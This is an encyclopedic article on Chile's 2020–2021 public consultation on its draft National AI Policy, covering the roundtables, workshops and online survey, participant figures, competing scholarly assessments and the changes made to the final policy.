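# Chile's 2020–2021 public consultation on its draft National AI Policy

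## How Chile drafted its AI policy and invited the public to take part

In 2020 and 2021, Chile's Ministry of Science, Technology, Knowledge and Innovation (Ministerio de Ciencia) asked the public to help shape the country's first National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy in two stages. During 2020, before a draft existed, people could hold their own discussions and send in the results, join regional workshops, or watch online talks. The ministry then wrote a full draft and put it online with a questionnaire, which 209 people and organisations answered between 15 December 2020 and 27 January 2021. The ministry revised the text and launched the policy in October 2021, with ten-year goals in areas including school teaching, computing infrastructure, consumer protection and gender.

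### From a presidential request to an open call

The ministry began working on AI in 2019, while it was still setting itself up. In the first half of that year, its officials and colleagues from the economy ministry and the General Secretariat of the Presidency compared the AI strategies that other countries had published. They also found more than 30 AI projects inside the Chilean state, some still being designed and others already running. The ministry gives this account in the decree that approved the policy, Ministerio de Ciencia's *Aprueba Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2021). After seeing the findings, President Sebastián Piñera asked the ministry for a national policy and an action plan. The ministry dates his request to August 2019 in its report on the online consultation (the results report), Ministerio de Ciencia's *Consulta Pública de Inteligencia Artificial* (2021).

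In September 2019 the science minister, Andrés Couve, brought together ten specialists to support the drafting. That month a Senate commission on science and future challenges also gave Piñera and Couve a report arguing that Chile urgently needed an AI strategy. Two academics who had led the Senate work then joined Couve's group, according to the draft policy, the Ministerio de Ciencia's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, bringing the expert committee to 12 members. Ten held university posts; the other two were the director of the state research agency and a data scientist at Airbnb.

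Andrea Rodríguez, a computer scientist on the expert committee, wrote in the months after the consultation that the experts offered ideas and reviewed the proposal, while a group under the ministry coordinated the work and wrote the text (Rodríguez, in *Hacia una política chilena de inteligencia artificial, nacida en contexto de pandemia*). The ministry also led an interministerial committee, which grew to include 12 ministries, four public agencies and the judiciary.

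The policy was due in April 2020. OECD's *AI National Policy* (2025), an entry in the organisation's database of AI initiatives, attributes the delay to social unrest in Chile and to COVID-19, and says the extra time made broad participation possible. *Building resilient technology policy through public participation*, by Guridi, Pertuzé and Cheyre, also points to pressure from groups that wanted a say, which came with the 2019 protests and then the pandemic. According to the paper, the government had first planned a top-down process led by experts, but officials responded to the pressure by opening up the process and leaving the expert committee with a purely consultative role. This is an insider's account, since José Guridi coordinated the drafting at the ministry. LATINNO's *Contributions to the National Policy on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a research database on citizen participation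 in Latin America, is consistent with it, dating the decision to involve the public to the end of 2019.

### Roundtables, workshops and webinars

In the first stage, the ministry published a tentative table of contents for the policy and invited any person or organisation to contribute to it. Its three topics later became the policy's three main parts, or axes: what a country needs to develop AI; the development and use of the technology; and ethics, regulation, and social and economic effects.

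Anyone could respond by setting up a self-convened roundtable (*mesa autoconvocada*). Each group organised its own meeting, discussed the whole outline or only the parts that interested it, and reported back through an online questionnaire, according to the OECD's *Chilean Participation Process on AI*. The ministry counted 70 roundtables with more than 1,300 participants. LATINNO gives 30 August as the closing date.

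The ministry convened the regional workshops and reports 69 regional tables (*mesas regionales*) with 400 participants. The OECD's entry describes 15 workshops, each split into several tables that worked on one axis each. The two descriptions agree if 69 is the total number of tables, which gives an average of between four and five tables per workshop and about six people per table. The participants discussed what AI might mean for their own territory and suggested policy actions. The ministry writes in the decree that it organised tables in every region, but according to the OECD's entry there was one workshop in each region except the Metropolitan Region, which contains the capital, Santiago. Residents of Santiago could still take part in the self-convened roundtables and the webinars.

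The 15 webinars covered AI from the perspective of different disciplines and had 28 speakers, half of them women. A notice on the news site Mediabanco describes a series running every Tuesday until 25 August.

The regional workshops and the self-convened roundtables attracted different people. The illustrated edition of the final policy, Ministerio de Ciencia's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, shows the shares by sector in a graphic. If the graphic's columns follow the order of their headings, academics made up 39% of the workshops, industry 30%, the public sector and civil society together 17%, and "others" 14%. At the roundtables, civil society had the largest share at 36%, followed by industry at 35%, academics at 22% and the public sector at 7%. Civil society organisations and citizens' groups therefore had a much larger share where they could call the meeting themselves.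 If the percentages count people, academia and industry still accounted for about 1,000 of the 1,700 participants in the two formats.

Much less is on record about what these people said. The ministry writes that it organised the contributions, analysed them in depth and combined them with the discussions among ministries and experts. Its account of the process does not attribute any proposal to a particular table, and once the material had been combined, a reader of the draft could not tell a workshop's idea from a committee member's. In the draft, the ministry refers to the contributions only in general terms. It notes that participants from different fields saw the topics as deeply interrelated, and it gives "citizen discussion", along with Chilean and foreign experience, as a reason for covering consumer protection, privacy, intellectual property and cybersecurity. Guridi and his co-authors,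 who worked with transcripts of the grassroots discussions, add that people usually argued from Chile's particular features, its deficits and the social goals that AI might serve.

In one webinar, María Paz Hermosilla, who directs a public-innovation laboratory at the Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, warned that Chile could reproduce gender bias, or even make some discrimination systemic, unless it changed how AI projects are designed and carried out. Gender became a separate topic in the draft, but it could also have entered through the expert committee, since Hermosilla was a member.

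### How many people took part

Published totals for the whole process run from 7,000 to about 10,000. Most of the spread comes from the webinars. In the illustrated edition of the policy the ministry puts their audience at more than 5,300 in the executive summary and more than 6,600 a few pages later, with no explanation for the difference. Each figure leads to its own total:

| Format | Lower webinar figure | Higher webinar figure |
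|---|---|---|
| Self-convened roundtables | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| Regional workshops | 400 | 400 |
| Webinars | 5,300 | 6,600 |
| **First stage** | **7,000** | **8,300** |
| Online consultation | 209 | 209 |
| **Both stages** | **7,209** | **8,509** |

The ministry used both sums. It reported more than 7,000 participants in the results report and more than 8,000 in the decree's opening recitals, although the figures in the body of the decree add up to 7,000. Coverage of the launch, for example by the local station Radio Antillanca, also used the higher number. The OECD's figure of more than 6,000 for the webinars also supports the higher number. Guridi and his co-authors give a total of approximately 10,000 people without a breakdown, almost 1,500 more than the highest sum that the ministry's own figures allow.

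Most of the people counted in these totals were an audience, so the totals don't measure how many people contributed to the policy. The OECD's entry sensibly lists the webinars under public awareness campaigns and the roundtables and workshops under consultations. With hundreds of people at an average webinar, few can have done more than listen or ask a question. The ministry took a more generous view, describing both webinars and workshops as spaces where Chileans could "co-construct" ideas about AI while learning about it. On a stricter count, about 1,700 people discussed the outline in the first stage and 209 commented on the draft in the second. Since anyone could take part in both stages, that is at most about 1,900 separate people, or about a quarter of the usual totals.

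### The draft and the rules for commenting on it

The ministry had planned to open the online consultation in November 2020 and did so on 15 December, three and a half months after the roundtables closed. The draft had one general objective: to empower the country to use and develop AI systems while encouraging debate on the ethical dilemmas and on the regulatory, social and economic consequences. Six principles were to guide everything else:

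- AI centred on people
- AI for sustainable economic development
- safe AI
- inclusive AI
- AI in society
- globalised AI

Under "AI in society", the ministry argued that experts alone could not deal with such a general-purpose technology, and that Chile should develop and update the policy through open deliberation. "Globalised AI" meant taking part in international forums and keeping to agreements Chile had signed, such as the OECD's principles on AI.

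The rest of the draft followed the three axes. The first, enabling factors, covered technological infrastructure, the development of talent, and data. The second, development and adoption, covered research, innovation, new businesses and the use of AI by companies and the state. The third, which the ministry noted was the most mixed, covered ethics, effects on work, consumer relations, intellectual property, cybersecurity and gender. Each topic had numbered objectives, each with a few "priority actions". For instance, the first infrastructure objective was to turn Chile into a connectivity hub for the southern hemisphere, and its actions were to form alliances within South America and build up the national network, including 5G. The ministry called these high-level proposals and said it would set priorities and add specific actions in the final version, so respondents could judge the policy's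 direction better than its detail.

Anyone in the country could answer without registering, either as an individual or for an organisation. The ministry treated personal data and opinions as anonymous. Respondents chose which sections to comment on, so many questions have fewer than 209 answers. They marked how far they agreed with each objective or principle and could add comments. Derechos Digitales, a digital rights group that took part, objected that the survey form left too little room for substantive analysis (*Consideraciones críticas sobre el borrador de la Política Nacional de IA*).

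Sources disagree on the closing date. InvestChile's *Chile to have a National Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2021), a notice from the state agency for foreign investment, gives 6 January. The results report gives 27 January, as does Ministerio de Ciencia's list of past consultations, which records dates and turnout, so the later date is safer. The same list shows that a consultation on gender equality in science, which the ministry ran in almost the same weeks, drew 1,550 people, more than seven times as many as the one on AI. The summer holidays and the pandemic cannot explain that difference in turnout.

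The ministry held the consultation under articles 10 to 12 of its general rule on citizen participation, which dates from 12 November 2019 (Subsecretaría de Ciencia, 2021). The rule is based on Ministerio Secretaría General de Gobierno's *Ley 20500 sobre asociaciones y participación ciudadana en la gestión pública* (2011), the law that gave Chileans a right to take part in the state's policies and programmes. In the results report, the ministry cites the three articles only for the requirement that the invitation be informed, pluralist and participatory. It mentions no duty to adopt comments, and LATINNO classes the earlier roundtables as non-binding too. It is less clear whether the articles required the ministry to reply to comments. The ministry did promise feedback on how it had used the contributions, and it gave this in the results report, with one explanation per section of the policy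 and no individual replies.

### Approval and publication

On 24 June 2021 a standing committee of ministers for science and technology heard how the policy had come about. It agreed to propose to the president that the work go ahead, and to oversee the policy's execution. Decree 20, which approved the final text, is dated 20 September 2021. The ministry presented the policy to the public on 27 October, according to the law firm Carey's *Chile presents its first National Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2021). That was a year and a half after the original target. The results report, which gave respondents the ministry's reasons for taking up some suggestions, also came out in October, about a month after the decree.

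The official gazette published the decree, with the full text of the policy, on 3 December 2021. On 28 January 2025, it published a second decree, the Ministerio de Ciencia's *Aprueba actualización de la "Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial"* (2025), which approves an update to the policy.

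## Two assessments of the process

José Guridi, Julio Pertuzé and Cristóbal Cheyre present the whole process as an example for other governments, because the policy won broad agreement and the next government kept it. Researchers at Derechos Digitales, the digital rights group that had criticised the survey form, found that the process was open but gave the public little influence over the decisions.

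### The case for the process

Guridi and colleagues followed the policy from 2019 to 2022 in a longitudinal case study, taking part in the work as well as observing it. They used interviews, official documents and transcripts of the grassroots discussions to trace which events led to which decisions. Their paper is short and does not quote from the interviews or transcripts.

Guridi and his co-authors start from the view that AI strategies often lapse when governments change. Mexico published one in 2018 and Argentina in 2019, each in the last year of a government. Neither country implemented its strategy in any depth, and neither successor government continued it. They think Chile avoided this because of how it made its policy.

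After the protests and the pandemic pushed the ministry to open up the process, it took input both before and after writing the draft. The authors argue that having both rounds made officials more accountable and built trust. Some expert groups complained that the ministry was letting "lay people" in. Officials responded by rejecting the division between experts and non-experts, which the authors argue also built trust. However, the authors did not measure trust, so their claims about it rest on their own reading of events.

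They also connect the participants' focus on Chile's own needs with the action plan, which included a US$5 million grant for economic recovery through AI and a public-private venture built on Chile's strength in astronomy. The plan also included a "sandbox", a scheme for testing new products under a regulator's supervision, for health care, logistics and financial technology. They cite the online consultation as evidence of consensus, since more than 80% of respondents backed the proposed topics and objectives.

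Guridi, Pertuzé and Zamora (2024), in *Supporting Participation Processes Using NLP in Constrained Resources Settings*, asked the narrower question of whether software could have sorted the roundtable contributions for the ministry. They also describe how the ministry did this by hand, which its own publications had left vague. The work had no budget. Two interns coded the material from the regional workshops, and senior officials reviewed it. The analysis took about four months, with regular reports to the expert committee.

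The researchers then ran a topic model on the same material, using a statistical method to find groups of words that tend to occur together, which they interpreted as themes. They matched the themes to the draft's 26 objectives and checked those without a match by hand. Participants had discussed 23 of the 26. The paper's online appendix lists the other three: using AI against climate change, using it to strengthen arts and culture, and watching for gender bias in automation's effects on jobs. The draft also had no objective for one clear proposal from the self-convened roundtables, to promote AI in health care.

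This is the best evidence that the draft and the discussions covered the same topics, but it only weakly supports the claim that the discussions shaped the draft. The ministry had given participants an outline with the same three main parts as the draft, so a large overlap was likely whatever officials did with the contributions. The themes are also broad, and a single one, on the need for infrastructure, training and data, matched 11 objectives. Finally, a topic model picks out what many people mention, so it could miss a concern that only a few tables raised.

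### The case against it

Hernández, Canales and de Souza compared Chile with Brazil, Colombia and Uruguay in *Artificial Intelligence and Participation in Latin America* (2022). They drew up six criteria from the literature on public participation and sent them as a form to participants in each country. They used official documents to complete the forms. The more criteria a country met, the higher they rated its participation.

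| Criterion | What the researchers asked | Finding for Chile |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility and openness | Could different groups hear about the process and join in without barriers of language, money, distance or disability? | Several channels of publicity, but no version in indigenous languages and no provision for blind people |
| Information and transparency | Was the invitation public, with enough information and time? | Open invitation, 30 days' notice and 42 days to comment, but only through digital channels |
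| Diversity | Did women, marginalised groups and people far from the cities take part, and did anyone encourage them to? | Figures on gender only, and only for the online consultation |
| Effectiveness of the consultation | Were the aims and rules clear, and were participants satisfied? | Two of three informants found the rules clear; satisfaction was low |
| Effective public engagement | How many people contributed, and did they have conflicts of interest? | A "respectable" 209 contributions, with nothing on affiliations |
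| Accountability and traceability | Did the organisers publish the discussions and give reasons for accepting or rejecting comments? | No positive finding |

The paper treats the lack of translation as a serious problem because AI systems can reinforce ethnic prejudice, and speakers of indigenous languages are among the people most exposed to that risk. It calls the number of contributions respectable compared with Chile's earlier consultation on cybersecurity, which drew 155 contributions from 43 participants.

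Two of the three Chilean informants were "little satisfied" with the process and the third was "somewhat satisfied". They thought the expert committee drew on too few disciplines and the ministry had ignored what the working tables said about the social and cultural side of AI. They also thought the participation lacked a stated purpose. The closest the researchers found was the ministry's aim of building "a highly participatory policy", which gives participants no idea what their contributions could change. Even so, the informants thought the final policy reflected the contributions to some extent.

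One informant complained, more seriously, that the authorities had already settled the consultation text and that it differed from the one experts had seen in their meetings. The same person objected to leading questions in the survey. Hernández and colleagues don't identify the informant or describe the differences between the texts. Officials may have kept editing after the last meeting, which would be normal, since the ministry wrote the text and the committee only advised. But if they changed the substance, the committee's review would have given credibility to proposals its members had never discussed. The complaint is weak evidence without a second witness or a copy of the earlier text.

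The comparison with the other countries is most useful on replies to participants. Uruguay answered each participant individually and explained why any comment was left out, which was easy with 20 comments. Colombia responded to 309 comments on its ethical framework for AI, although informants there found many of the answers lacking in substance. Individual replies were therefore feasible at the scale of Chile's consultation, though good ones would have taken more work.

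The authors concluded that all four countries' efforts to invite comment were "insufficient to empower citizens in decision-making". They cited a seven-level scale of engagement that ends with handing control to the participants. At the consultation level, people can make suggestions but have no assurance that anyone will use them. Chile's process fits that description well, and the ministry had never promised more.

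Much of the disagreement between the two studies comes from what they measure. Guridi and his co-authors look at how many people agreed with the text and whether the policy lasted, while Hernández and her co-authors look at what participants could see and influence during the process. A policy can win broad agreement and last even if participants could see and influence little of the process, so both assessments could be right about the facts.

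### Who made the assessments

Both studies come from people with a stake in the policy. Guridi was assessing his own work, since he was a coordinator of the drafting and the Ministerio de Ciencia credits him as one of the final policy's writers. His position gave him access to material that outsiders lacked, including the transcripts, but also reasons to see the process as a success. Pertuzé, an academic at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile, acquired his stake later, when he and Guridi were both on the consultancy team behind UNESCO's *Chile Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report*, which fed into the policy's update.

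The 2024 paper also contains a large error in the process's favour. It states that more than 200 institutions and 6,500 citizens evaluated the draft, but the ministry counted 209 respondents in all. The 6,500 may be a count of the webinar audience, since it is close to the ministry's higher figure for that audience.

Derechos Digitales had submitted comments and was unhappy with the outcome. The study thanks three people in Chile: Carolina Gainza, a literature scholar at the Universidad Diego Portales; Danielle Zaror, a member of an observatory on algorithmic transparency; and Patricio Velasco, who worked at Derechos Digitales. It also cites an article by Velasco to support its criticisms, so some of its evidence comes from a colleague. It doesn't name the three informants whose ratings it reports for Chile. Three people can point out faults in a process, but their low satisfaction is weak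 evidence of how the other participants felt.

The study also gives the ministry little credit for the first stage. It describes the discussions in that stage as debates on the draft, which did not exist yet. Under diversity, it reports a lack of information on groups far from the urban centre and does not consider the workshops the ministry held across the regions. Those workshops used an online whiteboard, so they may still have missed people with poor internet access. The findings on translation and disability are more solid because they concern what the ministry provided rather than the informants' opinions.

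### Did participation make the policy last?

Andrés Couve, the minister who oversaw the drafting, told InvestChile during the consultation that he wanted a policy that later governments could update and carry out. When Gabriel Boric's left-wing government replaced Piñera's in March 2022, it kept the policy, and in 2023 it began an update.

In its handover report, *Traspaso de Gobierno 2022-2026*, the Ministerio de Ciencia under President Boric called the 2021 policy a valuable basis. But it said that public bodies had principles without practical guidance for judging a system's risks, that coordination between ministries was weak, and that no law or dedicated institution supported the policy. It added that the spread of generative AI had made these gaps more pressing.

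The update began with an assessment that used a UNESCO method for measuring how ready a country is to adopt AI ethically. More than 300 people took part between June and September 2023, in six workshops around the country and one national online session. Each workshop had its own theme, such as work, democracy or the environment. Participants imagined Chile in 2050 and worked backwards to what the country should do now, according to Foresight Consulting (2024), which helped run the exercise. In the north they talked about AI in mining, and in the south about its environmental impact.

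An online consultation followed from January to March 2024, covering only the ethics and governance axis. It drew 640 people, according to the Ministerio de Ciencia's decree approving the update. That was three times as many as in the first online consultation, though far fewer people joined the discussions than in 2020. The government kept the original 2031 horizon but rewrote the general objective and reduced the principles to three. At the launch in May 2024, it presented 177 actions, a hundred of them due before Boric left office, and said 14 ministries would check progress twice a year (Marca Chile's *With more than 100 actions committed to by 2026, Minister of Science* (2024)).

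The policy outlasted the government that wrote it, but it is harder to establish that public participation was the reason. In the decree, Boric's ministry attributed the high level of consensus on the 2021 text to a broad participatory process, and said that the text had become a policy of the state. Foresight Consulting states that the strategy survived the change of coalition because the public had helped to draft it. Guridi and Pertuzé are on the firm's team, so this statement repeats their own claim and is not independent support for it.

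A competing explanation is that some of the same people stayed involved. Aisén Etcheverry, who presented the update as science minister, had sat on the expert committee when she headed the state research agency. According to a ministry release on Mediabanco, she reconvened the 2021 experts a month after becoming minister and added some new ones. "I was part of building the AI policy," she said in the release, and she credited the policy with the creation of two research centres. Her undersecretary, Carolina Gainza, led the meeting with her and is named in the critical study's acknowledgements for her help.

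This explains the update better than it explains the policy's survival, because Etcheverry became minister only in 2023, about a year after the change of government, and the policy had lasted until then without her. Nor was Gainza simply an insider protecting her work, since she had contributed to a study that criticised the process. At the meeting she called for a strategy built on rights, inclusion and participation in decisions. Etcheverry had entered the process through a committee that the previous minister chose, not through the roundtables. This weakens a possible argument that the open process gave people outside the ministry an interest in the policy and that some of them later came to power.

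A third possibility is that the policy was easy to keep. It had no law behind it and required very little of a new government, and ministers could change the parts they disliked. Late publication alone cannot explain the contrast with Mexico and Argentina, because Chile also published its policy in a government's final months. But the comparison cannot isolate the effect of public participation, because Guridi and his co-authors do not say how far the public took part in the Mexican and Argentine strategies.

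### Under the Kast government

The government changed a second time in March 2026, when José Antonio Kast succeeded Boric. In its handover report, the outgoing ministry recommended continuing the policy and preparing a new action plan for 2026 to 2028. By August, the ministry's new head, Ximena Lincolao, and her team had set six priorities of their own for 2026 to 2030, as Arriaza (2026) reported in *Ministerio de Ciencia fija seis ejes para 2026-2030*.

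Lincolao's best-known plans concern a separate AI bill, which Boric's government sent to Congress in May 2024. It sorts AI systems by risk and prohibits some uses. Lincolao called it incongruous and planned to replace the whole text, looking to the United States and Singapore for ways to attract investment (T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026)). Her version would drop the risk categories, according to Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026). By November her draft had met technical, legal and fiscal objections within the government, including one to a tax break for technology companies (Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026)).

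The policy formally runs until 2031, and no repeal has come to light. Neither has the new action plan that the outgoing ministry recommended. The 2026 change of government is a harder test for the policy than the 2022 change was, because Etcheverry and Gainza have left the ministry and the new minister wants to take AI regulation in another direction. Since a government can stop using a policy without repealing it, whether the ministries keep reporting on the remaining actions will be a better sign of the policy's durability than the absence of a repeal.

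## Who answered the online consultation and what they said

Guridi and colleagues base their claim of consensus on the online consultation, though one informant in Hernández and colleagues' study thought its questions were leading. The ministry's figures show that most respondents liked the draft's aims. This falls short of consensus because the respondents were a small, highly educated group, mostly men, and many of the aims were ones that few people anywhere would reject.

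### The respondents

Of the 209 respondents, 180 answered as individuals and 29 on behalf of organisations, and each response counted equally. The ministry did not break the organisations down by sector, so it is not known how many were companies, universities or campaign groups.

The respondents profiled in the Ministerio de Ciencia's results report were much more likely to be male and highly educated than Chile's population as a whole. Men made up 71.3% of respondents and women 21.1% (44 people), while 16 people chose neither option or preferred not to say. In the 2017 census, women were 51% of the population. About 87% of respondents had finished a university degree, and 59% had a master's or a doctorate, which only a small minority of Chilean adults hold. Forty-four respondents had doctorates, and only ten had stopped at school or technical training.

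The geographical skew was milder. The Metropolitan Region supplied 50.7% of the answers and has about 40% of the population. But nobody answered from Antofagasta, Maule or O'Higgins, three regions with some 2.6 million inhabitants between them, or about one Chilean in seven. People there had discussed the outline at the regional workshops, yet none of them commented on the draft. The northern zone as a whole produced about 12 answers. (The text of the results report gives the north two different shares, 14.4% and 5.7%; the chart shows that the larger one belongs to the centre.)

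The AI questionnaire's turnout of 209 people was ordinary for the Ministerio de Ciencia. It was the second highest of the five consultations on the ministry's list, which runs to 2023, behind the one on gender equality in science. The three that followed in 2023 drew 175, 97 and 68 people.

### How far they agreed

Respondents rated 33 statements: the general objective, the six principles and the 26 objectives under the three axes. The options were "strongly agree", "agree", "neither agree nor disagree", "disagree" and "strongly disagree", with a sixth category for people who did not know or did not answer. The agreement figures below combine "strongly agree" and "agree".

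| Statement | Strongly agree | Agree | Total | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teach AI skills and critical thinking in schools | 69.8% | 23.8% | 93.6% | 177 of 189 |
| Get industry and universities to collaborate on AI | 68.5% | 25.0% | 93.5% | 172 of 184 |
| Govern AI with respect for fundamental rights | 70.1% | 19.8% | 89.9% | 168 of 187 |
| General objective | 47.1% | 40.1% | 87.2% | 163 of 187 |
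| Principle of "globalised AI" | 44.4% | 36.4% | 80.8% | 151 of 187 |
| Protect workers facing automation | 54.5% | 26.2% | 80.7% | 151 of 187 |
| Raise women's participation in AI in industry | 60.4% | 19.3% | 79.7% | 149 of 187 |
| Make cybersecurity central to AI systems | 56.7% | 18.7% | 75.4% | 141 of 187 |

The ministry published percentages without the number of people, and said it had put the disaggregated results on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data. The counts in the last column are calculated from those percentages. For the general objective, the published shares are 47.1%, 40.1%, 4.3%, 6.4%, 1.6% and 0.5%. The only total that reproduces all six, up to the 209 people who took part, is 187, with counts of 88, 75, 8, 12, 3 and 1. So 163 people agreed with the objective, which is 87.2% of those who rated it and 78% of all participants. If the 22 people who skipped the question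 had all agreed, the share of all participants would have been 89%.

The same method gives a base of about 189 for the first axis, 184 for the second and 187 for the third, so most respondents seem to have gone through the whole form, although they could choose sections. A few figures are doubtful. For instance, the shares for the principle on sustainable economic development add up to 100.9%, and the results report puts several charts on one page without clearly showing which objective each belongs to. The table is correct if those charts follow the order of the objectives.

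Guridi et al. report agreement of nearly 90% with the general objective and more than 80% with the rest, which is a fair summary except for two objectives. Agreement with the cybersecurity objective was 75.4%, mainly because 19 people (10.2%) answered "don't know". Only 12 disagreed, and agreement was 84% among those who gave an opinion. Agreement with the objective on women in industry was just under 80%.

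Agreement averaged about 89% across the objectives in each of the first two axes and about 83% in the third, which dealt with ethics, law and social effects. Respondents supported building AI more than they supported most of the proposals for managing its consequences, though they strongly backed the rights objective. Agreement with each of the four gender objectives was between 79% and 83%, and an unusually large share of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed. Men outnumbered women by more than three to one, and a more balanced group might have answered differently, but the results report does not split the answers by gender.

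Outright opposition was rare. The most contested objective was for the state to identify the jobs most exposed to automation and help workers move to new ones, and only 18 people disagreed with it. Respondents accepted the general objective, but it had the second-lowest share of strong agreement among all 33 statements.

### Did the questions push agreement up?

The informant who objected to "highly suggestive questions" said they could produce agreement of up to 75% on matters such as the ethical principles. That figure is wrong, since every principle scored above 80%, but the error does not affect the objection.

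The wording partly supports the objection. Respondents were asked whether they agreed with statements, not to choose between policies or say what they would give up for one. The consumer objective, for example, was to promote transparent, non-discriminatory use of AI in digital commerce that respects data protection rules. Few people seem likely to disagree with that, and 88% agreed. Survey researchers also know that people tend to agree with statements put to them, whatever the content.

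Some statements also joined two ideas. For example, the ministry proposed to protect workers facing automation while "taking care not to harm" the adoption of technology or productivity. A trade unionist might support the first half and object to the second, but could give only one answer. In its comments on the draft, Derechos Digitales similarly argued that an agreement scale does not show when someone agrees with a concept but completely disagrees with how the ministry has formulated it.

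The group also worried that the scale draws people to the middle option, but this does not seem to have happened. The neutral share never went above 13.9% and was below 10% for most statements. If the format distorted the answers, it did so towards agreement.

One reply to the objection is that respondents did distinguish between statements. Even leaving cybersecurity aside, agreement ranged from about 80% to 94%, and people ticking "agree" out of habit would have produced a flatter result. This range shows that the answers carried information about which aims people preferred, but it does not show that the overall level of agreement was accurate.

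Respondents could also write comments, and some opposed the draft's priorities. The ministry had put technological infrastructure first in its first axis, ahead of training people. In the results report, it acknowledged "doubts and resistance" about putting the purchase of equipment before intellectual development in AI. Yet the three infrastructure objectives had each scored between 87% and 92%. A respondent could approve of every objective and still think the ministry had them in the wrong order. The comments allowed people to say so, but the percentages would have recorded only their approval.

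### What a self-selected group can show

The 209 respondents chose to take part, so they were not a random sample, and even perfect questions would not have fixed that. The 87.2% is therefore not an estimate of what Chileans thought, and a margin of error would be meaningless. The direction of the bias is unclear. People who work with AI had reason to welcome a policy that promised money and attention for their field, but critics also had a reason to respond.

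Because few people responded, a small group could also have changed the percentages substantially. Thirty more people opposed to the general objective would have lowered agreement from 87% to 75%. An organised campaign could easily have added that many responses, since respondents did not need to register. None did, which is modest evidence that the draft had not provoked strong hostility among people who followed the subject, but little evidence of the views of people who had never heard of the consultation.

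The later consultation on the policy's update also found "broad support" for the proposed content, according to Marca Chile, although a government of the opposite political camp had written the new text. Both drafts may have been popular, or people who volunteer to rate a government's high-level aims may usually approve of them. In the second case, a government can learn little about its particular text from their approval.

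Some organised groups did not feel part of a consensus. OptIA, a Chilean observatory on algorithmic transparency, wrote that the national strategy had not been sufficiently discussed and that civil society lacked representation in decisions about digital technology. Hernández and her co-authors thank an OptIA member in their critical study, so the two sources are not wholly independent.

The written comments are the more valuable part of the consultation, because a self-selected group is much better at finding faults in a draft than at showing how much support it has. A respondent who notices a missing safeguard helps the ministry even if no one else does. Having 44 people with doctorates in the group may even help in finding faults, although such a group will tend to miss those that matter to people with less schooling or without a good internet connection.

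### What people wrote

The results report summarises the comments section by section, usually when explaining a change to the text. It does not give the number of people who made each point, and it covers the suggestions the ministry accepted more fully than those it rejected.

One criticism was that the draft described measures at length without committing to them. On connectivity, the ministry conceded that it had explained the benefits of 5G in detail but said little about how to speed up its introduction. On university training, respondents wanted the text written as a commitment to close gaps through concrete actions. The comments on the second axis included a request for indicators and baselines on the use and productivity of AI, without which nobody could measure progress.

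Respondents also proposed additions, including incentives to bring specialists into academic posts, which would matter for the goal of having more people with master's degrees and doctorates in AI than the OECD average. On cybersecurity, they said it was imperative to control the risks of digitalisation, and they compared Chile's adoption of new technologies with the recommendations of other organisations. Informants in the study by Hernández and her co-authors said that at least one organisation asked the ministry to state clearly how important it was to pass new rules on personal data.

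Derechos Digitales provided the fullest set of comments on record. The group answered the questionnaire on time, but found the limit of 1,500 characters per comment "totally insufficient" and sent the ministry a separate six-page document. It pointed out that contributors had more room in the first stage, when they filled in a text file. It also complained that people had not been invited in either stage to question the policy's structure, which was the subject of much of its own criticism.

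Derechos Digitales began with the general objective. The first principle was to improve people's quality of life, but the objective was to empower "the country", which the group saw as an abstraction that hid conflicting interests within it. The group then went through the priority actions and found many of them empty. Under the action on alliances in South America, for example, the draft said only that the telecommunications undersecretariat would lead "multiple initiatives". Derechos Digitales wanted each action to have a responsible body and a deadline, as in Chile's open government plans. Other respondents had asked for something similar, and this criticism has the most support across the known comments.

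The group's larger proposal was to move regulation from the third axis, where it sat beside the effects of AI, to the first. It argued that regulation belonged among the conditions for developing AI because law determines which uses of a technology are legitimate. It also wanted the policy to centre on human rights instead of ethical principles, because states have agreed on human rights and have duties to uphold them, while there is no such agreement on the ethics of AI. Finally, it wanted gender to be considered throughout the policy.

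Derechos Digitales accused the draft of "techno-optimism". It argued that the ministry had not described how much Chile already used AI, and so had not shown which gaps the state needed to fill. The group's best example was Alerta Niñez, a government programme for identifying children at risk, which the draft presented as a successful use of AI in public services. Derechos Digitales doubted that the programme used AI at all, and noted that no public evaluation of it existed. Readers could check this objection against the record, and percentages from an agreement scale would not have revealed it.

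## What changed between the draft and the final policy

The ministry changed the policy a great deal after the online consultation. It cut the number of principles from six to four, raised the number of objectives from 26 to 28 and rewrote many of the actions under them. In the results report, it credits respondents with changes in nearly every section. Some of those changes were real, but many of the ideas were already in the draft. The ministry also gave no reasons for several of the most important changes, including the addition of a general objective.

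### Changes the ministry credited to comments

The best-documented change is the order of topics in the first axis, which is visible in the two texts and explained in the Ministerio de Ciencia's results report. The draft put infrastructure ahead of talent, and its short summary of the axis left talent out. Respondents objected to the order, and the final policy puts talent first. In the report, the ministry says it had not meant the original order as a ranking, but it accepted the point because trained people would let Chile supply AI solutions rather than just consume them.

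The changes on connectivity were similar. In response to the complaint about 5G, the ministry moved its long explanation of the technology to a footnote and promised to speed up tenders for fibre-optic lines in the north and far south. It also changed the aim of "minimum" quality standards for internet access to "high" ones, but this was mostly cosmetic, since the actions listed under that aim still refer to minimum standards.

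The ministry labels two objectives on talent as new. The first is on retraining workers, but the draft already had an action under vocational education to expand training for "all Chilean workers". The ministry turned that action into an objective with almost the same text, which it acknowledges in the results report.

The second objective commits the government to forecasting how many AI specialists the country will need, through a register of demand, regular foresight exercises and up-to-date training plans. The draft included forecasting for infrastructure and for jobs at risk from automation, but not for specialists. The ministry attributes the addition to "the contributions" but doesn't say what contributors asked for.

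The draft already called for "greener" AI with a focus on energy efficiency. The final policy adds incentives and a review of Chile's general environmental law. The ministry also lists environmental criteria for public funding schemes as an addition, but the draft included them in nearly the same words. The ministry does not mention that environmentally responsible AI, previously a separate objective, became an action under an objective on climate change.

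Respondents had also asked for indicators and baselines. The draft promised indicators under three objectives, for research, industry and the state. The ministry combined these into one objective at the start of the second axis, which makes them more prominent. It also changed most of the indicators to measure how productive AI makes organisations rather than how widely they use it.

The draft's principle on inclusive AI singled out gender and children. The final version adds sexual diversity, indigenous peoples, people with disabilities and the most vulnerable sectors of the economy. The ministry says it made these additions in response to the consultation.

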